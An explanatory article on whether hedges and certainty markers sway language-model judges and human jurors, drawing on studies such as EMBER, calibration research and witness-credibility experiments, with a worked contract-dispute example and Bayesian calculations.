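# How expressed certainty and hedging affect language models' judgments of credibility

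## What are hedges and certainty markers, and how do language models judge claims?

Hedges are words or phrases that express doubt about a claim, such as "I think" and "possibly", and certainty markers are ones that express confidence, such as "definitely" and "undoubtedly". People use both to help decide whom to believe. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge some claims too. Developers use them to grade other models' answers, and at least one large arbitration body uses one to draft decisions in real disputes. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether hedges and certainty markers change a model's judgment when the claim stays the same.

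Suppose a contractor bills a client for extra work, saying they agreed to the change by telephone, and the client denies it. Both write to an arbiter, the person or model that has to decide between their accounts. The contractor writes, "I believe we agreed on 3 May, though I am not certain." The client writes, "No change was agreed." The arbiter has to decide how much weight, if any, to give the difference in tone.

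Tone should count for very little if there is anything to check. An email of 4 May confirming the change would settle the matter, however either party writes. Without a record, tone is one of the few things left to go on, and it is hard to interpret. The contractor's doubt may mean that the memory is poor, or it may be what any careful person would write about a call that took place months ago. The contractor's "I am not certain" could also apply to the agreement or only to the date. The client's flat denial could rest on a clear memory, on no memory at all, or on a wish not to pay.

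### Words that mark how sure a speaker is

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is without changing the claim. A hedge is a marker of doubt (some papers say "weakener"). A strengthener is a marker of certainty, which linguists often call a "booster". A claim with neither is a plain assertion. The client's sentence is a plain assertion, although it sounds emphatic next to the contractor's. Experiments need to distinguish plain assertions from claims with strengtheners, because a model that rates hedged claims as less credible than plain ones may not rate strengthened claims as more credible.

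The word "hedge" comes from linguistics, where it first had little to do with confidence. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, argued that many ordinary sentences are true only to a degree. He drew on experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank animals by how well they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came first, then eagles, then chickens and ducks, then penguins, with bats last. Lakoff therefore considered "A penguin is a bird" less true than "A robin is a bird". He measured these degrees with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. For example, a man of 6 ft 1 might be tall to degree 0.95 but very tall only to degree 0.8. The sentence "he is not tall" then has the value 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

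Words such as "very" and "sort of" work on that scale and change what the speaker asserts. If the contractor had written "we more or less agreed", the claim would be about a vaguer agreement. "I believe we agreed" is still a claim about a full agreement, but it expresses less than full confidence that the agreement happened. Only "I believe" is an epistemic marker in the sense used here.

In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), the applied linguist Ken Hyland defines a hedge as a sign that a writer either is not fully committed to the truth of a claim or would rather not express that commitment flatly. A writer can therefore be sure of a claim and still hedge it, which makes hedges hard for any judge to interpret. Hyland gives several reasons why academic writers hedge. "X may cause Y" can describe the state of the evidence exactly, protect the writer's reputation if the claim later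 proves wrong, or show respect to readers who expect some say in whether the claim is accepted. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per thousand words, with about 137 in the average philosophy paper and 36 in the average physics paper. He attributes the gap to differences in subject matter and in what each discipline's readers will accept. A count of hedges is therefore a poor measure of doubt unless the judge knows the writer's discipline.

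The first step is to separate polite hedges from real doubt. Someone who has added up an invoice three times may still say "I wonder whether the invoice might be wrong" to be polite.

Evidential markers, such as "the contract says", "according to the site log" and "I've heard that", indicate where a claim comes from and should also be treated separately. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 ways of expressing a belief under four headings: evidence, certainty, grammatical form and tone. Appeals to authority, hearsay and reports of other people's beliefs go under evidence, while "definitely" and "might" go under certainty. An arbiter can check what the contract says, but "definitely" gives no source to check. Some wording is harder to classify, since "My brother believes we agreed" reports somebody else's state of mind, but "I believe we agreed"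 is normally just a hedge.

Some phrases come close to declining to answer. "I cannot say whether we agreed" contains no claim, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of test items that includes a harder case. One sample answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a television character, so it is a hedged answer. A judge that mistook the opening words for a refusal would mark it wrong, and the score would look the same as if the judge had penalized the hedge.

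| Wording | The contractor's sentence | What it adds to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | We agreed on 3 May. | Nothing |
| Hedge | I believe we agreed on 3 May, though I am not certain. | Doubt |
| Strengthener | We definitely agreed on 3 May. | Certainty |
| Evidential marker | According to my notes, we agreed on 3 May. | A source that the arbiter can ask to see |
| Declining to answer | I cannot say whether we agreed. | There is no claim |

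How informative a hedge or certainty marker is depends on the speaker's calibration, the match between how sure the speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Calibration can be judged only over many claims. Suppose a contractor says "I'm fairly sure" about twenty details of a job and the records confirm sixteen. A claim this contractor is "fairly sure" about then has about an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the contractor's "definitely" claims are also right sixteen times in twenty, "definitely" is no more informative than "fairly sure" when this contractor says it.

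Readers do not attach one fixed number to a phrase either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) showed model answers with varied expressions of confidence to native speakers of seven languages, and asked for the lowest and highest confidence that each answer's wording conveyed. The English ranges averaged about 23 percentage points. Speakers of Italian and Hindi gave the weakest hedges higher values than speakers of the other five languages did, so translating a hedge may change how much confidence it conveys.

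### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A language model continues the text it receives. To use one as a judge, someone writes a prompt that sets out the task, the material to assess and the form of the verdict, such as the single word "correct" or "incorrect". The model's continuation is the verdict. Unless the operator connects it to a search tool or a set of files, the model can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. The same text carries both the claim and its tone, and nothing in this setup prevents the tone from affecting the verdict.

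In pointwise judging, the model rates one answer at a time. EMBER has 2,000 items of this type. The judge sees a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer known to be correct, and decides whether the candidate is right. Some items require the judge to decide whether an answer is close enough. When the question is when jelly beans became associated with Easter, the reference answer is "1930s" and the candidate answer is the early 20th century, which the human graders accepted. Putting "I'm not sure" in front of the answer could change the judge's decision in cases like this.

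In pairwise judging, the model compares two answers and picks the better one. EMBER has 823 such items, each with one correct and one incorrect answer and no reference answer. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the usual fix is to show every pair twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. A judge that always picks the first answer would score 100 per cent if the correct answer always came first, but over both orders it scores 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

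A judge can sometimes check a claim without a reference answer. One EMBER pair asks for the first prime number above 50 and offers 53 and 51. A competent model can work out that 51 is 3 times 17, so it doesn't need to consider the speaker's tone, and it makes a mistake if the tone changes its verdict. For the telephone call of 3 May, no reference answer exists, and neither knowledge nor arithmetic can supply one. An arbiter who gives some weight to the contractor's doubt may be reasoning sensibly, provided that people tend to express more doubt when they are wrong. Applying results from quiz questions to disputes therefore requires care.

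### Testing the wording alone

The contractor and the client differ in tone, but they also make opposite claims, and only one of them gives a date. If the arbiter sided with the client, we couldn't tell whether tone was the reason.

Researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, a method from linguistics in which two texts differ in only one feature. In this case, a researcher would write the contractor's statement as a plain assertion, with a hedge and with a strengthener, show each version to the same model with the same reply from the client, and compare the verdicts. Each version should go into a fresh session so that the model does not see the others.

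*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* builds its pointwise items from quiz answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already graded. GPT-4o then added markers to these answers, drawing on the twenty hedges and twenty strengtheners most common in models' own output. Human annotators checked the results for correctness and fixed awkward wording. In the pairwise items, each answer can be plain, hedged or strengthened, which gives nine combinations.

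The team measured two things, and both are necessary. Say that a judge accepts 90 out of 100 correct answers in their plain form. With hedges added, ten of those verdicts flip to "incorrect" and two others flip to "correct". Accuracy falls by 8 points, from 90 to 82, while the "verdict switch rate" is 12 per cent. Had six verdicts flipped each way, accuracy would not have moved at all, although twelve answers would still have met a different fate because of a phrase. The change in accuracy shows the direction of a bias and the switch rate shows how easily the judge is swayed. (The judges in this study did, on the whole, mark hedged answers down.)

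It is hard to change how certain a sentence sounds without changing anything else. One of the strengthened EMBER answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which is correct but unnatural. A judge that marked it down might be reacting to the clumsy English rather than the certainty. Du and colleagues instead use fixed templates, putting 3,462 false claims into each of 19 forms to make 65,778 sentences. Templates give tight control over what changes, but the sentences are somewhat less varied and natural.

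### Where models already draft decisions

The clearest case outside the laboratory is the "AI arbitrator" run by the American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers private dispute resolution. The association opened it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, the model makes a "preliminary decision" and drafts the award. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the result. Both parties have to opt in. They can correct the model's summaries of their submissions, but they never see its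 analysis of the key issues or the draft award, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had yet to issue an award as of March 2026, and that the association expected to extend it to other types of case later in the year. How much human review is enough remains unsettled. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

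Although the model works only from documents, it can still encounter hedges, because the rules allow each side to file a written statement. Such a statement might say "I believe we agreed on 3 May, though I am not certain". An opinion piece on the association's site, *The AI Arbitrator: A Worthwhile Experiment*, argues roughly that without live witnesses, the model never has to decide whether a witness is credible. But working from documents removes only the witness's voice and face, and the hedge remains in the text. The model also summarises each side's case before it analyses the issues. If it summarised the contractor's sentence as "the claimant is unsure whether there was an agreement", a doubt that may have concerned only the date would become a doubt about the whole claim. The contractor could object to that summary but could not see how much weight the doubt carried in the draft award.

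## How much does a speaker's certainty say about whether a claim is true?

One of two common views is that the contractor's doubt should count for nothing. Adding "I believe" to a statement months later cannot change whether the parties agreed on 3 May, so if a judge accepts the plain sentence and rejects the hedged one, one of those verdicts must be wrong. Tests such as EMBER rest on this view when they count the verdicts that change after someone adds a marker.

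The other view is that a speaker's doubt is evidence about whether a claim is true. People with a poor memory of an event often admit that they are unsure, so a judge who ignores hedges loses information. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, apply this view to language models by using the hedges in an answer to predict whether it is right.

Both views can be right, in different situations. A hedge is connected to the truth of a claim only through what the speaker knows. Someone with poor information is more likely to be wrong and also more likely to hedge. A judge who can check the claim, as with the prime number above 50, does not need this indirect evidence, but one who cannot may have little else.

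This makes it harder to interpret experiments in which researchers add the hedges themselves. In EMBER's pairs, both correct and incorrect answers receive hedges, so within the experiment a hedge doesn't indicate which answer is right. A judge model without a reference answer isn't given that information, so if it marks the hedged answer down, it may be applying a rule that works reasonably well when speakers choose their own hedges. That rule doesn't justify the lower mark when the judge has the reference answer and can check correctness directly.

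### Putting a number on a hedge

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the adjustment:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is right before the judge considers the wording. Even odds, or 1 to 1, mean a 50 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is how often speakers hedge when they are right, divided by how often they hedge when they are wrong. If the ratio is 1, a hedge is not evidence either way. The further it falls below 1, the more a hedge should lower the odds. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

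In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models hedge when they are wrong and when they are right. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and a version without the key name, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers did not ask the models to express doubt. Two raters marked the answers for correctness and coded their wording. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones.

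The models hedged 11.1 per cent of their right answers and 24.7 per cent of their wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for a hedge is 0.111 / 0.247, or about 0.45. Starting from even odds, a hedged answer has a probability of about 0.31 of being right. The ratio for an unhedged answer is 0.889 / 0.753, or about 1.18, which gives a probability of about 0.54. A hedge shifts the odds much more than its absence does because these models seldom hedge, whether they are right or wrong.

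About 56 per cent of the answers in the study were right. Starting from that figure instead of even odds, which were used for convenience, the rule gives a hedged answer a 36 per cent chance of being right. This agrees with the direct count by Sadi and colleagues, who found that 64.0 per cent of hedged answers were wrong.

Suppose the contractor and the client disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the arbiter has no evidence except that only the contractor hedges. If the contractor is right, the probability of a right speaker hedging and a wrong one not hedging is 0.111 × 0.753 = 0.084. If the client is right, the probability of the reverse is 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.220. The odds that the contractor is right are therefore 0.084 / 0.220 = 0.38, which is a probability of about 0.28. If both or neither had hedged, the hedging would not help the arbiter decide between them.

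| What the judge sees | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| One hedged answer | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| One unhedged answer | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| Two opposed accounts, one hedged | 0.38 for the hedger | 0.28 for the hedger |
| Two opposed accounts, both hedged or both unhedged | 1 | 0.50 for each |

It doesn't take much other evidence to outweigh this. The contractor's account becomes the more likely one if there is a record that is more than about 2.6 times as likely to exist if the parties agreed as if they did not. An order for new materials on 4 May might well be such a record. A judge who has checked a claim and is 99 per cent sure of it would drop only to 98 per cent on seeing a hedge, even if the hedge kept its full weight as evidence. A judge with a reference answer is already certain whether the claim is true, so a hedge would not change the judgment at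 all.

The figure of 0.28 also depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real dispute. Multiplying the rates assumes that, once we fix who is right, the two speakers' wording is independent, but parties who have read each other's statements may adjust their tone in reply. The rates also come from models' answers to quizzes, where nothing was at stake, whereas a party to a dispute may leave out its doubts in order to win. I would not expect a claimant's lawyer to leave "I am not certain" in a statement as often as a chatbot does.

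How strongly a hedge suggests that an answer is wrong also depends on the question. On the complete questions, the models hedged 8.2 per cent of right answers and 22.3 per cent of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.37. With the key name missing, the rates were 16.4 and 27.3 per cent, a ratio of 0.60. If right and wrong answers were equally common, a hedged answer would have a 27 per cent chance of being right in the first case and a 38 per cent chance in the second. This is probably because some of the doubt in the second case was about what the question meant. The same can happen in a dispute if the parties never settled what "the change" covered. The contractor may remember the call perfectly and still hedge about whether they agreed to it.

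### How well hedges separate right from wrong

A judge who relied on hedges alone would do only slightly better than chance on these answers. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

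Sadi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56, and their hedging rates show why it is so low. In about 22 per cent of such pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge. In about 8 per cent, only the right one does. In the other 70 per cent the two answers match, and the judge can only guess. Adding half of that 70 per cent to the 22 gives about 0.57. (The published figure also takes strongly assertive wording into account.)

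Most wrong answers (75.3 per cent) had no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8 per cent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super, so an unhedged claim is slightly better evidence of truth from some models than from others. Strengtheners appeared in only 2.1 per cent of wrong answers, too few to draw many conclusions about them. The "unhedged" group also mixes plain assertions with weak qualifiers such as "likely". The two raters at first agreed only moderately on how to code the wording, so they had to reread the definitions and code it again.

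Hedges seem more informative when someone asks for them. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave 80 models a hard multiple-choice exam and told them to hedge if they were unsure. Another model then rated how sure each answer sounded, from 0 to 1. Most AUROC scores fell between 0.70 and 0.78. The comparison with 0.56 is loose, because the questions were different and a rating from 0 to 1 makes finer distinctions than three categories do. Some small models also scored well for a reason unrelated to hedging. They often gave malformed answers, which the rating model treated as unsure and which were usually wrong.

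Tao and colleagues also found that hedges distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better in subjects such as maths and physics than in law and history, by more than 10 per cent on average. This limits how much hedges help an arbiter, because maths answers are also among the easiest to check.

Human witnesses are also less likely to be right when they hedge. In *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) showed 22 psychology students a one-minute film of a staged stabbing and then interviewed them about it. The students had no reason to lie, so their errors were errors of memory. Each hedge in a statement multiplied the odds that the detail was right by about 0.53. For the models, the odds that a hedged answer is right are 0.38 times those for an unhedged one.

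The witnesses' hedged details were still mostly right. The fitted equation implies that details with no hedge were right about 85 per cent of the time, and those with one hedge about 75 per cent. An arbiter who treated "I think" from an honest witness as a sign of probable error would usually be mistaken. That is because these witnesses were right about most details overall, whereas the arbiter in the telephone dispute knows that one of two accounts must be wrong.

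Hedges carry some of the same information as other signs of effort. When Gustafsson and colleagues also accounted for long pauses, filler words such as "well" and the witness's own confidence rating, the figure for each hedge rose from 0.53 to 0.70. An arbiter who treated a hedge, a pause and a low confidence rating as separate evidence would double-count some of the doubt. Effort can also have causes other than a weak memory. According to *Memory accuracy, suggestibility and credibility in investigative interviews*, speaking a second language is often tiring in itself, which may make hesitant speech a less reliable sign of error.

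### Whether a model's hedges follow its own confidence

A hedge can signal an error only if the speaker is less confident when wrong and the wording reflects this. Researchers can test the second condition separately in a language model, because they can estimate the model's confidence without looking at its hedges. A common method is to ask the same question many times. A model that gives the same date nine times out of ten is more confident than one that gives it four times out of ten.

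In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used this method to give each marker a value. They scored each sentence by the share of repeated answers that did not contradict it, so a sentence that two reruns in ten contradicted scored 0.8. A marker's value for a given model is the average score of that model's sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences that score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its value is 0.7. The test is generous because a model could use "perhaps" when it is nearly certain, which no human reader would expect, and still pass as long as it did so consistently.

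The 13 models tested mostly did not manage this across 11 sets of questions. A marker's value stayed fairly stable within one set but shifted between sets. For GPT-5, a marker's value differed from the model's actual confidence in new sentences by an average of 0.11 when the questions came from the same set, and 0.26 when they came from a different one. Different markers also had similar values.

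The models kept their markers in a fairly steady order from one set to the next, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between the orderings was 0.88 when "no hedge" counted as a marker and 0.27 when it did not (1 would mean the same order every time). For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, excluding "no hedge" made almost no difference. For most of these models, a judge therefore has some reason to treat "I think it was 3 May" differently from "It was 3 May", but much less reason to separate "probably" from "possibly".

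Terranova and colleagues studied how much information about a model's confidence is lost when the model expresses it in words. In multiple-choice tests, they compared the probability that a model assigned to its chosen option with the confidence that readers would infer from its hedges, which they estimated from a survey of native speakers. The probabilities predicted how often the model was right better than the hedges did. In open-ended answers, the hedges did slightly better, but both were poor. The average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers was about 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for probabilities. The study used small to medium-sized models and tested only a few of them on open-ended answers.

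Part of the trouble is that models struggle to choose words that match a probability, even when they don't have to judge their own confidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated forecasts and asked them to describe each one with a phrase from a fixed list, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally chose the same phrase each time they saw the same forecast, but they did not reliably choose phrases that expressed greater likelihood when the probability was higher. They did even worse when describing how uncertain the forecast itself was. Giving them the key figures, already calculated, did not solve the problem.

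### What readers take "probably" to mean

To use a hedge as evidence, a judge has to decide how much doubt it expresses. People broadly agree on how to rank hedges by likelihood but agree less on the probability each one expresses. They disagree most about "possible", which some put near zero and others near 50 per cent, so an average value matches few readers' interpretations.

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models interpret expressions of uncertainty as people do. They showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker describes a belief using one of 14 expressions, such as "likely" or "doubtful". Readers could not check the claims, one of which was that the speaker's boss has two pets. They had to estimate how probable the speaker thought each claim was, regardless of their own view. Seven of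 the ten models tested gave estimates similar to people's.

The models had trouble judging a speaker's confidence when they could check the claim against their own knowledge. Whether the claim was true changed their estimates far more than it changed people's. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". One headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, while the other said only that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between early vaccination and autism.

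The second headline may be more responsible to publish, but the habit is a problem in a judge. In Bayes' rule, the judge's prior view of a claim is separate from the evidence in the speaker's wording. If a judge reads "probable" as weaker because it already doubts the claim, and then combines that reading with its doubt, it counts the doubt twice. The risk should be smaller in cases like the telephone call, where the model has no knowledge of its own to draw on.

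Newer models still assign probabilities to words such as "likely" much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give probabilities for 11 words and phrases, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. Models and people ranked the phrases in the same overall order and gave almost the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other phrases, the models tended to give higher numbers. They put "possible" at about 51 per cent on average, against 37 for people, and their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, against 85 for people. So if models turn out to judge hedged claims more harshly than people do, it is unlikely to be because they assign these words lower probabilities.

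The smaller models were much less reliable. In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B's were off by 27.7 points, more than the 25 it would have averaged by answering "50" every time. The study tested words on their own, with no claim attached, so it doesn't show whether newer models still let their own beliefs affect how they interpret a speaker.

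A judge that interprets expressions of certainty exactly as people do can still misjudge how likely a particular speaker is to be right. Duan and colleagues took the average values people assign to 115 markers, such as "I think" and "very likely", from earlier research. They then estimated a second set of values for GPT-4o, choosing the numbers that best predicted which of its answers to science questions were right. "I think" had a value of 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for people, while "very likely" had a value of 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for people. The exact values deserve some caution because "likely" received a value of zero, which would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word. It is more plausible that there were too few examples.

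The broader mismatch also shows up in the predictions. On school maths problems, the human values gave an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-4o, which is worse than guessing, so an ordinary reader would have trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Values fitted to the model raised the score to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others, with scores of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions. A judge could therefore use general patterns in how models hedge, but it would do better if it were told which model wrote the answer.

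## How do human judges and jurors treat confident and hedging speakers?

People who cannot check a claim tend to side with whoever sounds surer. A model arbiter would replace or assist a person, so a bias it shares with people is a weaker objection to using it than one that people don't have. Most of the human evidence comes from experiments with financial advisers and court witnesses, and some newer studies look at people reading AI systems' answers.

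### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, used the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and makes more correct predictions. In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. According to an early press release about the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and predicted the same number correctly, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

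To see what the students were giving up, suppose both advisers call 18 of the 24 stocks correctly (these figures are invented). The first always says she is 75 per cent sure, which matches her record. The second always says 95 per cent. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The first adviser scores 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.19, and the second scores 0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.23. A client who only wants to know which way each stock will move would do equally well with either adviser, but one who uses the second adviser's probabilities to decide how much to invest will invest too much.

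A liking for decisive advice may explain part of the students' response to confidence, but it can't explain all of it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, mention a suggestion by Keren and Teigen that extreme forecasts appeal to people because they separate the options more sharply. But in Price and Stone's second and third experiments, confidence also affected how much the students thought each adviser knew, and in the third it affected how many correct predictions they thought each adviser had made.

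The evidence is less clear about who most favors overconfident advisers. Price and Stone found that students with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little room for doubt. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so the two results may be compatible. Professional arbiters could plausibly be less impressed by confidence than typical students, but neither study tested arbiters.

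### "Powerless" speech in court

The best-known courtroom experiment started from real testimony. Conley, O'Barr and Lind, in *The Power of Language* (1978), describe how their team taped every criminal trial in one North Carolina court over the summer of 1974. Some witnesses used many hedges, intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely", filler sounds such as "uh", polite forms such as "sir", and a rising tone that made statements sound like questions. The researchers called this style "powerless" because poor and uneducated witnesses were the most likely to use it. Women used it more often than men, while well-educated white-collar men and expert witnesses of both sexes mostly avoided it.

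To test its effect, the team had actors record a stretch of powerless testimony twice, once as it was and once with most of those features removed. They did this with a female witness and again with a male one, which made four tapes. In one example, a lawyer asks how long the witness waited for an ambulance. The powerful answer begins "Twenty minutes", and the powerless one begins "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes".

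Each of 96 undergraduates heard one tape and rated the witness from −5 to +5. The case was a claim for damages after an ambulance carrying a critically ill patient collided with a car, and the witness was a friend who had been in the ambulance.

| | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on the tape | 2 | 22 | 2 | 21 |
| Hesitations | 13 | 73 | 18 | 51 |
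| Intensifiers | 0 | 35 | 0 | 31 |
| Rating: telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Rating: competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |

Both witnesses seemed less truthful and much less competent in the powerless style, though the facts were the same. But the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the hedges, because any of several differences between the tapes could have lowered the ratings. The powerless tapes had about twenty more hedges, 33 to 60 more hesitations and over thirty more intensifiers, and they ran about two minutes longer.

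The powerful witnesses used no intensifiers and very few hedges, so most of what they said was close to plain assertion. The result therefore doesn't show that jurors reward strengtheners such as "definitely", which belonged to the style that listeners trusted less. Conley and colleagues suggest that a witness who overuses such words gives listeners the impression that they need not take the rest of the testimony seriously.

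Later experiments varied these features separately. *The Evaluative Consequences of Hedges, Hesitations, and Intensifies* (Hosman, 1989) found that hedges and hesitations each affected how authoritative and sociable a speaker seemed, and that neither changed the effect of the other. *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) used a simulated trial and found that speakers seemed most authoritative when they used few of either. Both features also affected judgments of guilt. *Powerful and Powerless Language Forms* (2006) compared hedges, intensifiers and tag questions (such as "isn't it?") with powerful messages, and found that the four differed in how dynamic and how much in control they made the speaker seem. Hedges alone therefore probably hurt a speaker's image. Most of these ratings concern the speaker, though, and listeners can still believe someone who doesn't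 impress them.

If arbiters do mark this style down, they mainly disadvantage the people who use it most. A site labourer and a company director might remember a conversation equally well but describe it very differently. An arbiter who treated the labourer's "I guess" as a sign of poor memory would partly be responding to education and social position.

### When an error comes to light

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that witnesses lost more credibility for an error if they had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one of their tests, in which people read testimony about a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they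 found the unconfident witness more credible. The error was unrelated to the accident, but it showed them how far they could trust each witness's confidence.

Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) asked people to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident, a task closer to an arbiter's. People believed the witness who was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choices. The researchers propose that listeners presume a speaker is well calibrated until they get evidence against it.

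It can be sensible to prefer a witness who sounds certain. Suppose that half of all witnesses are careful and half are careless, and that both kinds hedge equally often. Careful witnesses are right 95 per cent of the time when they sound certain and 70 per cent when they hedge. Careless ones are right 55 per cent of the time however they sound. A listener who cannot tell the two kinds apart should expect confident claims to be right 75 per cent of the time and hedged claims 62.5 per cent.

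Now suppose each witness is found to be wrong about one detail. Careful witnesses get only 5 per cent of their certain claims wrong, against 45 per cent for careless ones, so the chance that the certain witness is careful drops from 50 per cent to 10. Careful witnesses get 30 per cent of their hedged claims wrong, so an error in a hedged claim is weaker evidence of carelessness, and the chance that the hedging witness is careful drops only to 40 per cent. The certain witness's next claim then has a 59 per cent chance of being right and the hedging witness's next hedged claim has a 61 per cent chance, so the listener should now favour the hedging witness slightly.

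In the dispute over the telephone call, the arbiter may never learn who was right about 3 May. But if the client has also flatly denied receiving materials on 4 May, and a delivery note with the client's signature turns up, the client's other flat denials should carry less weight. If the contractor had written "I think the delivery was on the 4th" and the note showed the 5th, the contractor would lose much less credibility.

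### Whether anyone checks

Price and Stone's students had information about the advisers' records and still favoured the overconfident one, while Tenney's participants turned against the confident witness. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because confidence was easier to compare with accuracy in Tenney's study. A list of stock forecasts takes some work to assess, whereas Tenney's participants saw an obvious error.

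To test this, they asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with lottery tickets as a reward for accuracy. After a first guess, each person got advice from a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and could then revise the guess. Confident advisers said they were about 95 per cent sure on average and cautious ones about 30 per cent. Some advisers were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five. Because the researchers set confidence and accuracy independently, confidence carried no information about who was right. (They expressed it as percentages, so the study does not test hedging words directly.)

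The team measured reputation by having participants rate the adviser's competence, reliability and similar qualities on a five-point scale. They measured influence by how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 and settled on 166 had moved 16 of the 20 pounds, a score of 0.8.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They gave the lowest ratings to confident advisers who were wrong, averaging 2.23, compared with 2.84 for cautious advisers who were just as wrong. Among accurate advisers, they rated the confident ones higher than the cautious ones, at 4.00 compared with 3.67. The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser had been.

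| Feedback on accuracy | Credibility: confident v. cautious | Influence: confident v. cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 2.39 v. 2.98 when wrong; no clear difference when right | 0.72 v. 0.63 (no clear difference) |
| None | 3.54 v. 3.20 | 0.93 v. 0.60 |
| For sale, at one lottery ticket a time | No clear difference | 0.77 v. 0.54 |

When people received no feedback, they moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's figure, whether it was right or wrong. Their credibility ratings were more guarded. Confident advisers of unknown accuracy scored 3.54, compared with 4.41 for those known to be accurate. So people may express reservations about a confident speaker but still follow the advice. An experiment that measured only credibility ratings would have missed much of the effect.

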